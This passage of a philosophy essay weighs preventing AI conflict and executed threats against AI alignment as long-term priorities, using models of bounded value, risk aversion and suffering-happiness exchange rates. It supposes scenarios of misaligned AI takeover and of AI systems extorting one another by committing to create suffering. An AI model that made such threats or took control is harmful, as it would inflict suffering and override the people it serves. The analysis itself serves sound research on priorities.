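MacAskill and Assadi agree with Bostrom about the importance of the long-term future but reject Maxipok. They think it rests on an assumption, which they call Dichotomy, that the future will almost certainly be worth either close to nothing or close to some very high value, and that nothing people do can move it anywhere in between. If that were true, the only way to do much good would be to make the high-value futures more likely.

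Their example of what goes wrong otherwise is a choice about whether to form a world government. Forming one would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in a more authoritarian society, making the future 5% less valuable. Relative to a safe and free future, the expected value is 99% without the government and 95% with it. Following maxipok would still mean forming the government, because the rule considers only the risk of catastrophe.

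Maxipok has the same problem with AI conflict. A war between aligned AIs that destroyed a fifth of the reachable resources would probably not be an existential catastrophe, since a vast and good future would remain. Preventing it would therefore have no value under maxipok. In expected value, however, a 10% chance of such a war is as bad as a 2% chance of losing everything.

Bostrom defends Dichotomy by arguing that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might later achieve 90%. One argument for this is that people's selfish wants run out as they get richer while their moral aims do not, so very rich people would spend almost everything on doing good. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wants may never run out, such as a wish to collect galaxies, and that moral aims can be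 mistaken, so a rich civilisation might fill space with temples to its god. A dictator could also avoid hearing moral arguments so as not to be persuaded by them.

Dichotomy might also hold if value has a fairly low upper limit. A hundred billion people living free and wonderfully happy lives might already be close to the best possible future. A war that destroyed nine-tenths of the reachable resources would then hardly matter, provided enough remained for such a society, and the upside-focused case for conflict work would nearly vanish. But MacAskill and Assadi find it very implausible that badness has a similar limit, since a hell ten times larger seems about ten times worse. Without such a limit, the worst possible future would be more than 10²² times as far below zero as the best is above it, and even a minuscule chance of it would outweigh all the good. Anyone who dismisses ordinary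 war losses because value has a low upper limit therefore ends up with an extreme version of the downside-focused view, on which executed threats could matter enormously.

A third defence is that the best use of resources may be so much better than the others that any future without it is worth almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. Some people report experiences they would trade years of ordinary life for, and in one survey over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But few people would swap ten years at the level of their best moments for a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten years worth nothing to them. This suggests they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than their own best moments.

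Even if the best use is that much better, different groups may divide the future between them. This objection seems to me to bear most directly on conflict.

Suppose an aligned AI controls 40% of the reachable resources and unaligned AIs control the rest. The future is then worth 40% of what it could have been. If the aligned AI lost half its resources in a war, or gave them up under threat, 20% of the possible value would be lost without a takeover or any change in the AIs' goals.

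Such losses could also be permanent. MacAskill and Assadi think star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, because they are far apart, distant targets are hard to aim at, and defenders can threaten to destroy their own resources. Whoever first settles a region might then keep it indefinitely. A war or successful extortion while groups were still dividing up space would fix their shares for as long as the resulting division lasted.

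Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. If someone gives some weight to an all-or-nothing distribution of future value and some to a smoother one, the average of the two is not all-or-nothing. MacAskill and Assadi admit that this argument can fail, because the all-or-nothing distribution would dominate the average if the best futures were far better under it. They answer that comparing theories in this way lets whichever theory posits the largest stakes determine the result, however unlikely that theory is.

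These points weaken Maxipok more than they weaken the conditional-value argument. The formula behind the table already counts partial losses, and alignment still comes out ahead in most of the table. MacAskill and Assadi say that reducing existential risk remains important, and propose adding other "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Preventing a 1% chance of a war that would destroy a tenth of the future's value would just meet that threshold. Preventing a 10% chance of a takeover that would destroy nearly all of it would be worth about 100 times as much. For reducing conflict to compete with alignment on upside-focused grounds, wars or threats would have to be fairly likely in futures where aligned systems hold a large share, and those systems would have to lose much of what they hold as a result.

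## The case for preventing threats without a suffering-focused ethics

On an upside-focused view, preventing AI conflict can compete with alignment as a priority only if such conflict tends to occur in futures that would otherwise have gone well. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill in the series *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), offers a reason to expect this. It argues that a very good future would most plausibly come about through trade between groups with different values, and that the same bargaining makes extortion possible.

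### Why a good future may depend on bargaining

They measure futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future, roughly the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is 1. A mostly-great future scores above 0.5, and they doubt that civilisation would reach one by accident. On many moral views, the best uses of resources are far better than nearly all others, so a free, rich and happy civilisation could still achieve only a small part of the possible value.

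People might eventually agree on what is best and pursue it together, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is unlikely. Today nearly everyone values health and wealth, partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement may not last once technology lets each group pursue its ultimate aims directly. Even people who learned the truth about ethics might not care enough to act on it. So Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in a world where some people have good values and bargain with the rest.

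Suppose most people would be content with a pleasant and fairly familiar society, while a small minority wants to create as much happiness as possible anywhere. If the majority got the Milky Way and the minority got the other 20 billion or so galaxies within reach, both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Superintelligent AI could make such bargains much easier, since it might find deals that humans would miss and write contracts that nobody could break.

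Trade achieves less between groups that always want more resources. For example, two people who worship different gods have little to offer each other, because no act of worship serves both. Many more people may come to always want more once they are rich enough to satisfy their ordinary wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in 100 were altruistic, altruists might make up about one in ten of the people who always want more.

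The technology that makes contracts binding could make threats binding too. MacAskill's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* describes groups that modify themselves, or make binding commitments, to produce things others consider bad unless the others pay. Extortion has no targets under a lone ruler and many in a world of groups with different values, but that divided world is also where trade could do the most good.

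### What threats cost

A threat can do damage even if nobody carries it out. People with good values may be less willing than others to make threats, in which case they would lose resources to extortion and gain none from it. They could lose most of their resources this way, and if they refused to pay, the threats might be carried out.

In a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate how much value the future would lose if executed threats took up 1% of all resources and produced the worst possible results. If goods and bads weigh equally, the future loses 2 percentage points of its value, one because those resources produce nothing good and another because they produce something bad. If bads weigh 100 times as much, the other 99% of resources contribute 0.99 and the threats subtract 1, so the future is slightly worse than extinction.

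A person could reach the second result without giving suffering any special moral weight, because some bads may take far fewer resources to create than goods of the same size. If a given amount of energy could produce 100 times as much misery as happiness, threats would do the same damage as if each unit of misery counted 100 times as much.

Alice could also threaten to destroy something Bob loves, or to stop producing it. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry less about these threats because Alice can usually put more pressure on Bob, for the same sacrifice, by threatening a specific harm. Their argument therefore applies mainly to threats to create something bad, and much less to wars that only waste resources.

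Law might not solve the problem of value-destroying threats. Existing legal systems prohibit blackmail and agreements made under duress, but it is hard to define a rule that covers every such threat. A legal system that reliably prohibited them would also have to last and be acceptable to groups with very different values.

### Views on which value has a limit

How bad a threat is also depends on how value adds up. On the simplest unbounded view, twice as many equally good lives are always twice as good. A 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is then better than a guaranteed utopia confined to the solar system. Many people find that hard to accept. One response is that value is bounded above, so additional good things add less and less as the total approaches a ceiling.

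A bounded view needs a rule for combining goods and bads. It can aggregate them jointly, by subtracting the bads from the goods and then applying the limit to the result, or separately, by applying a limit to each and then adding the two scores.

An illustrative formula shows the difference. Let *x* units of good be worth *x*/(*x* + 1) and *x* units of bad be worth −*x*/(*x* + 1). One world has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another has 5 units of good and no bad. Joint aggregation gives the first world 9/10 and the second 5/6, so the first is better. Separate aggregation gives the first 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41, and the second 5/6, or about 0.83, so the second is better because the one unit of bad subtracts more value than the five extra units of good add.

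Now suppose one unit is what a star system can hold, so that a single utopian star system brings the value of goods halfway to its ceiling. A civilisation fills 10²² star systems and devotes 1% of them to executed threats. Its goods score almost exactly 1 and its bads almost exactly −1, so the total is almost exactly zero. Life is wonderful in 99 of every 100 star systems, yet on this view the future is hardly better than extinction. The first few thousand good systems bring the goods close to their ceiling, so the rest add almost nothing to offset the bads.

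Preventing 99% of the threats in this civilisation would barely help, since 10¹⁸ star systems of bads still score about −1. The total reaches 0.5 only when the bads shrink to a single star system, which is one part in 10²². If the lower limit were −2 instead of −1, the original total would be about −1. With no lower limit, the future would keep getting worse as the threats grew.

The table gives Forethought's results. The middle column applies if executed threats take up a small but meaningful share of resources, and the last applies if something prevents them.

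| Moral view | Prospects with executed threats | Prospects without them |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded above, joint aggregation, bads don't weigh very heavily | A mostly-great future is likely | A mostly-great future through trade |
| Bounded above, joint aggregation, bads weigh heavily | A mostly-great future is unlikely | A mostly-great future through trade |
| Bounded above and below, separate aggregation, lower limit at least as far from zero | Both limits are reached, and the total is zero at most | A mostly-great future through trade |
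| Bounded above, separate aggregation, lower limit much further from zero or absent | The future is probably worse than extinction | A mostly-great future through trade |
| Unbounded above, bads don't weigh heavily | Uncertain, and unlikely if other groups' aims are hard to combine with this view's | Trade falls short of a mostly-great future |
| Unbounded above, bads weigh heavily | A mostly-great future is unlikely | Trade falls short of a mostly-great future |

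Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most of the views they considered are sensitive to executed threats, and that people should try hard to prevent such threats "even if doing so is itself costly". Preventing them clearly changes the prospects in the second, third and fourth rows. In the last row, it could turn a bad future into a good one, though not a mostly-great one.

The rows aren't equally plausible, though. *No Easy Eutopia*, an earlier essay in the series, finds problems with every kind of bounded view. If value has a lower limit, a view that aggregates goods and bads separately could recommend adding any amount of misery to a world already near that limit in order to gain a small amount of good. If a view aggregates them jointly, a tiny change can make a huge difference to a world's value. For example, a million galaxies of misery might be exactly offset by a larger number of happy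 galaxies, so that the whole is no better than extinction, and adding one utopian star system would then make it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the least implausible bounded view aggregates separately and has no meaningful lower limit. This is the view in the fourth row, where threats do the most damage.

But it may be more natural to apply the limit to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of other civilisations. Humanity could then change the total only slightly, and over such a small range a curve is almost a straight line. In practice, people with this view would behave as if value were unbounded, so they belong in the last two rows. The first four rows cover only views that put a limit on the difference humanity makes. Someone with such a view can prefer one option even if another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level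 of value for the universe as a whole.

The separately aggregating views are also sensitive to more than threats. If one part in 10²² is enough to spoil the future, incidental suffering or a few isolated sadists could spoil it too. The last column is right about these views only if bargaining also removes nearly all the other bads. That may be possible, because people who need only a few star systems' worth of goods could spend the rest of their resources paying others to stop causing harm.

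### How much this adds to the case for conflict work

MacAskill's best guess is that the future, if humanity survives, will be worth 5–10% of the best feasible one. Survival includes avoiding permanent disempowerment by AI, so the estimate covers futures where alignment works well enough to prevent a takeover. He previously put the figure below 1%. Some of the essay's arguments brought him close to 10%, and further analysis lowered this a little. Much of his optimism comes from the possibility of trade. He says it puts the value comfortably above 1%, but adds what he calls a big caveat, "at least when putting s-risks to the side".

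Threats account for only part of the gap between 5–10% and 100%. Most people might fail to find or pursue the best values even without extortion. So the estimate doesn't show that preventing threats would recover most of the missing value.

Preventing threats could matter more than preventing takeover even for someone who isn't suffering-focused. Suppose that surviving futures are worth 0.1 on average and a takeover is worth zero. Moving one percentage point of probability from takeover to survival then adds 0.001. Suppose also that a future of successful trade is worth 0.5, and that executed threats would reduce it to zero. Moving one percentage point from the version with executed threats to the version without them adds 0.005, five times as much. Preventing threats adds more in this example because it preserves futures in which trade would have worked, which are worth more than the average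 surviving future.

On an unbounded view that weighs goods and bads equally, survival comes out ahead in the same comparison. Executed threats that take up 1% of resources reduce value by at most 0.02, so lowering their probability by one percentage point adds at most 0.0002, a fifth of the gain from survival. The two results differ because of a disagreement about whether a small quantity of bads can cancel a vast quantity of goods, not because of suffering-focused ethics.

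Moorhouse and MacAskill write in their Forethought essay that they have "not particularly dug into" the issue of threats, "despite its importance". They add that there is very little public writing on it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. They give no probability that anybody will carry out a large threat and no estimate of the resources involved. "A small but meaningful fraction" is an assumption, and most of the table depends on it.

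MacAskill suspects that securing very good futures is generally a higher priority than work on s-risks, although he is "far from certain". His draft work on moral uncertainty gives bads about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods, but he expects people to create bads less often than they miss chances to create goods, and he thinks s-risks are hard to reduce.

Public discussion of the essay has touched on threats only briefly. One reader of MacAskill's summary asked whether blackmail would still be a problem if there were objective moral truths, since more intelligent agents should make fewer moral mistakes. It could be, because an agent can make a threat without being mistaken about morality. Alice may know that harming animals is wrong but care more about Bob's resources.

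In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one reader argued that if threats and other obstacles will probably prevent a near-best future anyway, it may be wiser to make reliable improvements to society than to aim for such a narrow target. Moorhouse told a different participant that the *Better Futures* series left out negative futures to keep its argument focused, and that neither he nor MacAskill thought such futures were very unlikely or worth ignoring.

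### Aversion to risk

Someone who thinks value is unbounded and weighs happiness and suffering equally could still give priority to preventing the worst outcomes because they are averse to risk. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, introduces risk aversion with the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. At one nature reserve, she is certain to see 49 new species. At another, she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second offers 50 on average, but it seems reasonable for Sheila to choose the first.

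The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows this choice. Ordinary expected value weights each outcome by its probability. Buchak's theory instead applies a function, which represents the person's attitude to risk, to the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. The outcome's weight is this transformed probability minus the transformed probability of doing better. If the function squares each probability, bad outcomes get more weight than their probabilities, and good outcomes get less.

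Suppose three outcomes are worth +1, 0 and −1, with chances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The chances of getting at least +1, at least 0 and at least −1 are 0.5, 0.9 and 1, and their squares are 0.25, 0.81 and 1. The best outcome's weight is the first square, 0.25. Subtracting each square from the next gives the other two weights, 0.56 for the middle outcome and 0.19 for the worst.

| Outcome | Probability | Weight when chances are squared |
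|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.56 |
| −1 | 0.1 | 0.19 |

The expected value is 0.4, but the risk-weighted value is only 0.25 − 0.19, or 0.06. Consider two projects that each raise expected value by 0.05. The first moves 0.05 of probability from −1 to 0. The chance of getting at least 0 rises from 0.9 to 0.95, its square rises from 0.81 to 0.9025, and the risk-weighted value rises by 0.0925. The second moves 0.05 of probability from 0 to +1. The chance of +1 rises from 0.5 to 0.55, its square rises from 0.25 to 0.3025, and the risk-weighted value rises by 0.0525. The first project is therefore worth about 1.8 times as much to this risk-averse person.

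The three outcomes could stand for a good future shaped by aligned AI, an empty future under a lone misaligned AI, and a future full of suffering from executed threats. Preventing the threats is then the first project and alignment the second. A war that only destroyed a good future would move probability from +1 to 0, so preventing it would bring the smaller gain. Risk aversion therefore supports preventing the worst threats more than it supports preventing conflict in general.

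The size of this advantage depends on how likely the best outcome is. If chances are squared, a small shift away from the worst outcome is worth at most twice its expected value, while a small shift towards the best outcome is worth twice its expected value multiplied by the chance of the best outcome. Someone who gives the best outcome a 90% chance and the worst a 1% chance would value the first kind of shift only about 10% more than a shift of the second kind with the same expected value. If they gave the best outcome a 10% chance instead, they would value the first kind almost ten times as much. Pessimists about alignment therefore have more reason to follow this argument than optimists do.

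### Which risks a cautious person should avoid

*How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a report by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, distinguishes three kinds of risk aversion: aversion to the worst states of the world, to actions that make no difference or do harm, and to acting on probabilities that are mostly guesswork. Buchak's theory represents the first. The other two could count against research on AI conflict, because any one project may well achieve nothing and nobody has good estimates of how often AI systems would carry out threats.

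The report compared charitable projects under each attitude to risk. Assuming that the effects of existential-risk work would last 10,000 to 100,000 years, it found such work 5 to 100 times as cost-effective as the next-best option, both in expected value and under aversion to the worst outcomes. But even a slight aversion to making no difference made the riskier of the two existential-risk projects worse than doing nothing. Rethink Priorities plans to use risk-weighted theories alongside expected value in its decisions, partly to find options that look good under several of them.

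In this model, aversion to the worst outcomes favoured preventing existential catastrophe because losing the future was among the worst things that could happen. The possible states of the world varied in whether hens suffer, whether shrimp suffer, and whether a catastrophe destroys the value of the future. None included a long future worse than extinction, and adding such a state can reverse the conclusion.

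In the status quo of Pettigrew's model, a long happy future has a 1 in 100,000 chance, extinction within a century has a 1 in 100 chance, and a long miserable future has a 1 in 10 million chance. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to middling futures. The miserable future is as bad as the happy one is good. In expected value, a charity that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 does as much good as adding about a billion years of extremely happy human life.

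Now suppose the donor raises each chance to the power 1.5, a milder transformation than squaring. In the birdwatching example, this donor would value an even chance of 100 species or none about as highly as a guaranteed 35. The happy future gets a weight of about 3 in 100 million and the miserable one about 15 in 100 million, although the happy one is 100 times as likely. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely by the same proportion, but the added risk of misery matters more to this donor. The theory therefore ranks a charity that would bring humanity to a painless end above doing nothing, and doing nothing above preventing extinction.

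The ranking can depend on how good the best future would be, though it doesn't depend much on how likely extinction is. If art, knowledge and other goods made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, the donor would go back to preventing extinction. With a power of 1.6, even making it eight times as valuable would not be enough to change the donor's choice.

Many people will take the recommendation to hasten extinction as proof that the argument has gone wrong somewhere. Pettigrew presents the argument as a challenge to longtermism, which gives top priority to securing a long and good future, and not as a case for acting on that recommendation. The bounded views face a related objection. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that joint aggregation with no lower limit, or a very low one, may favour extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a much larger chance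 of a near-best one.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that a risk-averse person would do better to work directly on whatever could make a long future miserable. Suppose one project moves a percentage point of probability from the miserable future to extinction, and another moves it from the miserable future to a middling or happy one. The second is better whatever one's attitude to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mention permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming as possible targets, and preventing executed threats would fit the same argument. They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully, and think that trying could make a miserable future more likely.

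Their reply answers the objection to work on preventing threats, but only partly answers the objection to work on preventing extinction. A donor in Pettigrew's model would still think that saving humanity did more harm than good unless it also improved the future's prospects enough. Anyone this averse to risk is downside-focused in practice, even if they value happiness as much as they dislike suffering.

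Pettigrew also argues that people who aren't risk-averse should decide as if they were when their choices could harm others. His example is a mountaineer who is leading a roped group and can't consult the others before a dangerous climb. If she knows that some of them would rather turn back, it seems right to do so. Many future people will probably be risk-averse, so decisions about their world should perhaps give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

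Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to expose others to serious harm without their consent would explain this intuition more naturally, though they don't claim that such a duty exists. They also point out that present choices affect who will exist, and therefore what attitudes to risk those people will have. In one of their cases, a couple can have a cautious child now, whose life will be either very happy or very unhappy, or a bold child later, whose life will be merely satisfactory. The cautious child would have preferred the safe option, but the bold child would have preferred the gamble. If the parents defer to whichever child they will actually have, either choice is wrong. The same difficulty would apply to choices about AI that determine who lives in the distant future, so the decision-maker's own attitude to risk is the firmer basis for this argument.

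## How much an executed threat should weigh against a good future

Two people who share the same forecasts and attitude to risk, and who put no limit on the value of happiness, can still rank threats and alignment in opposite order if they weigh suffering against happiness differently. The exchange rate between the best and worst uses of resources, *k*, measures this difference.

### A simple model

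Every number in this model is illustrative. Let a good future be worth 1 and a misaligned future 0. If a share *f* of the good future's resources goes to executed threats, the other resources contribute 1 − *f* and the threats subtract *fk*, so the future is worth

*(1 − f) − fk.*

The future is worse than an empty one when *f*, the share of all resources that threats take up, is greater than 1/(1 + *k*). This threshold is half at *k* = 1, about 1% at *k* = 100, and about 0.1% at *k* = 1,000.

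Suppose one project moves a percentage point of probability from a good future with executed threats to the same future without them, and a second moves a percentage point from a misaligned future to a good one without threats. The first is worth *f*(1 + *k*) times as much as the second, where *f* is the share of resources taken up by threats and *k* is the weight on their harm. If *f* is 1%, the ratio is 0.02 at *k* = 1, about 1 at *k* = 100 and about 10 at *k* = 1,000. The weights of roughly 4 to 10 in MacAskill's draft work give a ratio between 0.05 and 0.11.

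The share of resources that threats take up matters about as much as the exchange rate, *k*. The two projects are equally valuable at *k* = 9 if that share is 10%, at *k* = 99 if it is 1%, and at *k* = 999 if it is 0.1%. Forethought assumes 1%, but a threatener that wants only a concession may need much less.

### When misaligned futures also contain suffering

A misaligned future is worth zero only if it contains no suffering, or just enough happiness to offset it. Suppose instead that it contains no happiness, and as much suffering as if a share *s* of its resources went to the worst possible use. For example, an AI might spend 5% of its resources on programs that produce a fiftieth of the suffering that the worst use of those resources would, which makes *s* 0.1%. This future is worth −*sk*, so alignment gains 1 + *sk* and the ratio becomes *f*(1 + *k*)/(1 + *sk*).

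On a purely suffering-focused view, a good future has no value, and alignment matters only to the extent that it averts suffering. Preventing threats averts *f* units of the worst use and alignment averts *s* units, so the ratio of their values is *f*/*s*, regardless of *k*. The table shows the ratio when threats take up 1% of resources.

| Exchange rate | No suffering in misaligned futures | *s* = 0.1% | *s* = 1% |
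|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| *k* = 100 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| *k* = 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 0.9 |
| A good future counts for nothing | Alignment is worth nothing | 10 | 1 |

In the last column, misaligned futures contain as much suffering as the threats do. Someone who cares only about suffering then values the two projects equally, and everyone else prefers alignment. So a high exchange rate isn't enough to make someone prioritize preventing threats. They must also expect threats to cause more suffering than an indifferent AI would.

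Alignment could also create targets for threats. If threats of this size were carried out in one in ten aligned futures, then at *k* = 1,000 and with no suffering in misaligned futures, the expected harm would almost exactly cancel the value of alignment. On the purely suffering-focused view, the same one-in-ten chance would cancel that value if *s* were 0.1%. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor judges alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly positive for downside-focused views if researchers give little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive if they give them a lot.

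### What the exchange rate compares

Gloor estimates that a view becomes downside-focused if it treats reducing extreme suffering as perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as important as creating the best happiness. He thinks priorities are less clear at lower rates and depend on the details of the view. In the model without suffering in misaligned futures, rates of 100 and 1,000 are the break-even points for threats that use about 1% and 0.1% of resources.

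A rate like "100 to one" means little until someone specifies what it compares. One person may be comparing a day of torture with a pleasant day at the beach, while another is comparing the extremes that engineered minds could reach. Gloor thinks the extremes are the relevant comparison for the long-term future, since an advanced civilisation might produce states far better or worse than any human has felt. Presumably nobody alive has experienced either extreme, which he takes as a reason to be very uncertain about the rate.

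The exchange rate depends on facts as well as moral views, because misery may take fewer resources to produce than happiness. Someone who sets the rate at 100 entirely for that reason might revise it a great deal on new evidence about minds and energy. They would have less to revise if they reached 100 partly by giving suffering ten times the moral weight of happiness.

### Why pain seems stronger than pleasure

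Many people would refuse a minute of the worst pain they can imagine even if a minute of the greatest pleasure came with it. This seems to support a high exchange rate between suffering and happiness, but the preference may be a product of evolution. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, describes an explanation from the researcher Carl Shulman. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a single event, while the best single event gives it only a chance at one pregnancy, or some status that may later attract mates. Natural selection would therefore make a deadly injury more painful than sex is pleasurable.

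Selection may also have limited how much pleasure animals can feel. An animal that could give itself unlimited pleasure would stop looking for food. There is no similar risk with pain, because no animal is tempted to give itself unlimited pain. *Hedonic asymmetries*, an online essay, adds that an animal usually loses little by fearing and avoiding something harmless. A reply to the essay points out that if strong pain and extreme pain keep animals away from fire equally well, selection would not favour the milder one.

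On this account, the imbalance between pain and pleasure is a feature of evolved brains. Engineers might build minds whose pleasures are as intense as the worst pains, so the exchange rate between the two could be much closer to 1 for an advanced civilisation.

Corns (2018), in *Rethinking the Negativity Bias*, argues that psychologists should reject the widely accepted general principle that bad things have stronger effects than good ones. If she is right, there is less of an imbalance to explain by evolution, and high exchange rates lose some of their support from psychology. But even if the principle doesn't hold for ordinary experiences, torture could still be worse than any human pleasure is good.

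The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics* accepts that a single death probably cost our ancestors more offspring than a single success gained them, but disputes the conclusion drawn from this. It suggests that animals may seek food and mates mainly to relieve cravings. Selection would then have adjusted the strength of the cravings, and there may be no pleasure above complete contentment. Some people who have felt extraordinary bliss hold a similar view. The reply cites the meditator Roger Thisdell, who denies that pleasure exists as a positive counterpart to suffering.

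Most people are far from both the greatest possible pleasure and the worst possible suffering, so their limited experience does not favour only one side. Evolution may also have biased people towards accepting that happiness can outweigh suffering. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger describes an "existence bias", a readiness to do almost anything to go on living, which would make it hard to conclude that life is not worth its suffering.

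The Center for Reducing Suffering's main reply is that equal intensity would not imply equal importance. Someone can believe that engineered bliss could match torture in intensity and still think it far more urgent to stop the torture, because the absence of bliss does not make anyone suffer. This reply is fair, since the evolutionary argument removes one reason for a high exchange rate but does not show that the rate is low.

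### Whether pleasure and pain cost the same to produce

Shulman asked in a 2012 essay whether pain and pleasure are equally energy-efficient. He imagined hardware that produced as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and other hardware that did the same for pain. *Hedonium*, an encyclopedia entry on an online forum, credits him with the names hedonium and dolorium for resources arranged in these two ways. His default guess, by symmetry, was that pleasure and pain would be equally efficient. He thought people's and animals' choices, and the number of neurons involved, supported this. If he is right, *k* would be 1 for someone who gives pleasure and pain equal weight.

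Knutsson (2017) objects that this comparison has no clear unit. For example, nobody could say whether fear or pride takes less energy to produce without deciding how much fear equals how much pride, and he thinks pleasure and pain raise a similar problem. One proposed unit is the smallest change a subject can notice. A human might report such changes in an experiment, but it is unclear how to count them in a fish, let alone a machine. A machine might also go through a huge number of these changes without suffering very much.

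Hardware for pain could produce the same total per unit of energy as hardware for pleasure and still reach far greater intensities. Knutsson also notes that Shulman's comparison leaves out the cost of designing and building the hardware, which might be lower for pain. And a good future may need more than pleasure. Many people want freedom, knowledge and real relationships, which could take far more space and energy than pleasure alone. A hell would need none of these, so this difference would push *k* above 1 even if Shulman were right about pleasure and pain.

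Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, compares what happiness and suffering do in the brain. Both seize attention, leave strong memories and change later behaviour, and pain urges an animal to stop what it is doing while pleasure urges it to continue. Their effects on hormones and heart rate are less symmetric, but he doubts that these effects are most of what matters. He complicates the comparison with a simple learning program whose rewards run from 0 to 1. Nothing in the program determines which reward is neutral. If 0.5 is neutral, a reward of 0.7 cancels one of 0.3, but if 1 is neutral, nearly everything the program experiences is suffering.

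Tomasik concludes that pleasure and pain could be roughly symmetric in principle, but he gives suffering priority on moral grounds. In his main example, pressing a button creates one mind in torture and two in bliss of about the same intensity. He finds it obvious that nobody should press it, and suspects that at least half of people would agree.

If the intensities really are equal, refusing to press the button implies an exchange rate above 2. To support a rate of 100, people would have to refuse even if the button created a hundred blissful minds alongside the tortured one. They might also refuse because they dislike inequality or don't want to cause torture themselves. Tomasik replies that the case is no better if one person alternates between an hour of torture and two hours of bliss, since during the torture that person would rather not exist. He also expects most future suffering to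 come from people actively creating more minds, as the button does.

### Suffering that no happiness can offset

Some people think no finite exchange rate is high enough. Toby Ord's 2013 essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* distinguishes several views that give priority to minimising suffering. On a weak view, suffering counts for more than happiness, at a finite rate or on a sliding scale. On a threshold view, some amount of suffering outweighs any amount of happiness. On a lexical view, even the slightest suffering outweighs any amount of happiness, and happiness only breaks ties. On an absolute view, happiness counts for nothing, as in the bottom row of the table.

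Ord objects to the absolute view by imagining a joyful utopia that is about to lose nearly all its happiness, leaving its people with muzak and potatoes. Someone with an absolute view wouldn't care whether this happened. Someone with a lexical view would destroy the utopia's joys to save one inhabitant from pricking a thumb on a rose thorn. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* replies that both examples start with the utopia, so any change looks like a loss. It proposes choosing which of two worlds to create instead. Nobody in the plainer world is bored or disappointed, and choosing it then seems less strange.

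Ord argues against threshold views by imagining a long line of pains from agony down to a pinprick, each barely milder than the one before. If each pain is only finitely worse than the next, agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick, and enough happiness could outweigh it. A defender of a threshold would have to say that one tiny step makes an infinite difference. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that the argument assumes what it needs to prove by treating the badness of every pain as an ordinary number that can be added to others. A person can think that agony is worse than any number of pinpricks without calling it infinitely bad.

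Tomasik suggests that the threshold naturally falls where the person suffering would no longer agree to continue for any later reward. Similarly, though, someone experiencing extreme pleasure might accept any amount of later suffering to make it last. Tomasik thinks there is no impartial standpoint for settling such trades, and he sides with the person being tortured.

### An argument from milder premises

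In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) derives a threshold view from claims that many people would accept separately. One is that some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. Another is that enough bad lives, even if each is only slightly bad, would outweigh any number of good lives added with them.

He also assumes that one can rank any two populations, that the rankings are consistent (if A is at least as good as B and B as C, then A is at least as good as C), and that people whom a choice leaves unaffected make no difference to it. The argument then has two steps:

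1. A single tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Suppose it were no worse than a million of them. Then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion times a million slightly bad lives, which contradicts the premise about torture.
2. Take a paradise of any size. By the premise about good lives, some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh it. One tortured life is worse than all of those together, so one tortured life outweighs the paradise.

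Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion. He thinks its biggest problem is that it appears to make human extinction desirable, since some future person will almost certainly have a terrible life. One way to reduce this problem is to set the threshold at suffering so severe that perhaps nobody will ever experience it. This helps much less with executed threats, because a threatener may try to cause exactly that kind of suffering.

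Dropping the assumption that one can rank any two populations doesn't help much either. The argument then shows only that some larger number of tortured lives, such as ten billion, outweighs any paradise. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ expected future people, so a threat that affected one in a billion billion of them would reach that number.

People who want to avoid the conclusion therefore have to reject one of the two main premises. If they reject the premise about torture, they would most naturally hold that enough lives that fall just short of being worth living are worse than ten billion lives of agony. If they reject the premise about good lives, they can hold that some lives are so good that they make up for any number of slightly bad ones. For example, they might compare populations first by deep goods such as autonomy and meaning, and use trivial pleasures and pains only to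 break ties. Some finite number of deeply good lives could then outweigh a tortured one.

Threshold views also have trouble with risk. If nothing can offset torture, even the tiniest reduction in its probability seems to matter more than any amount of happiness. This would apply to work on alignment as well as work on threats, because a misaligned AI might also cause suffering beyond the threshold. A threshold view therefore leads back to the ratio *f*/*s*, but counts only suffering beyond the threshold. This favours work on threats if the programs an indifferent AI runs would suffer only mildly.

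### Averaging across moral views

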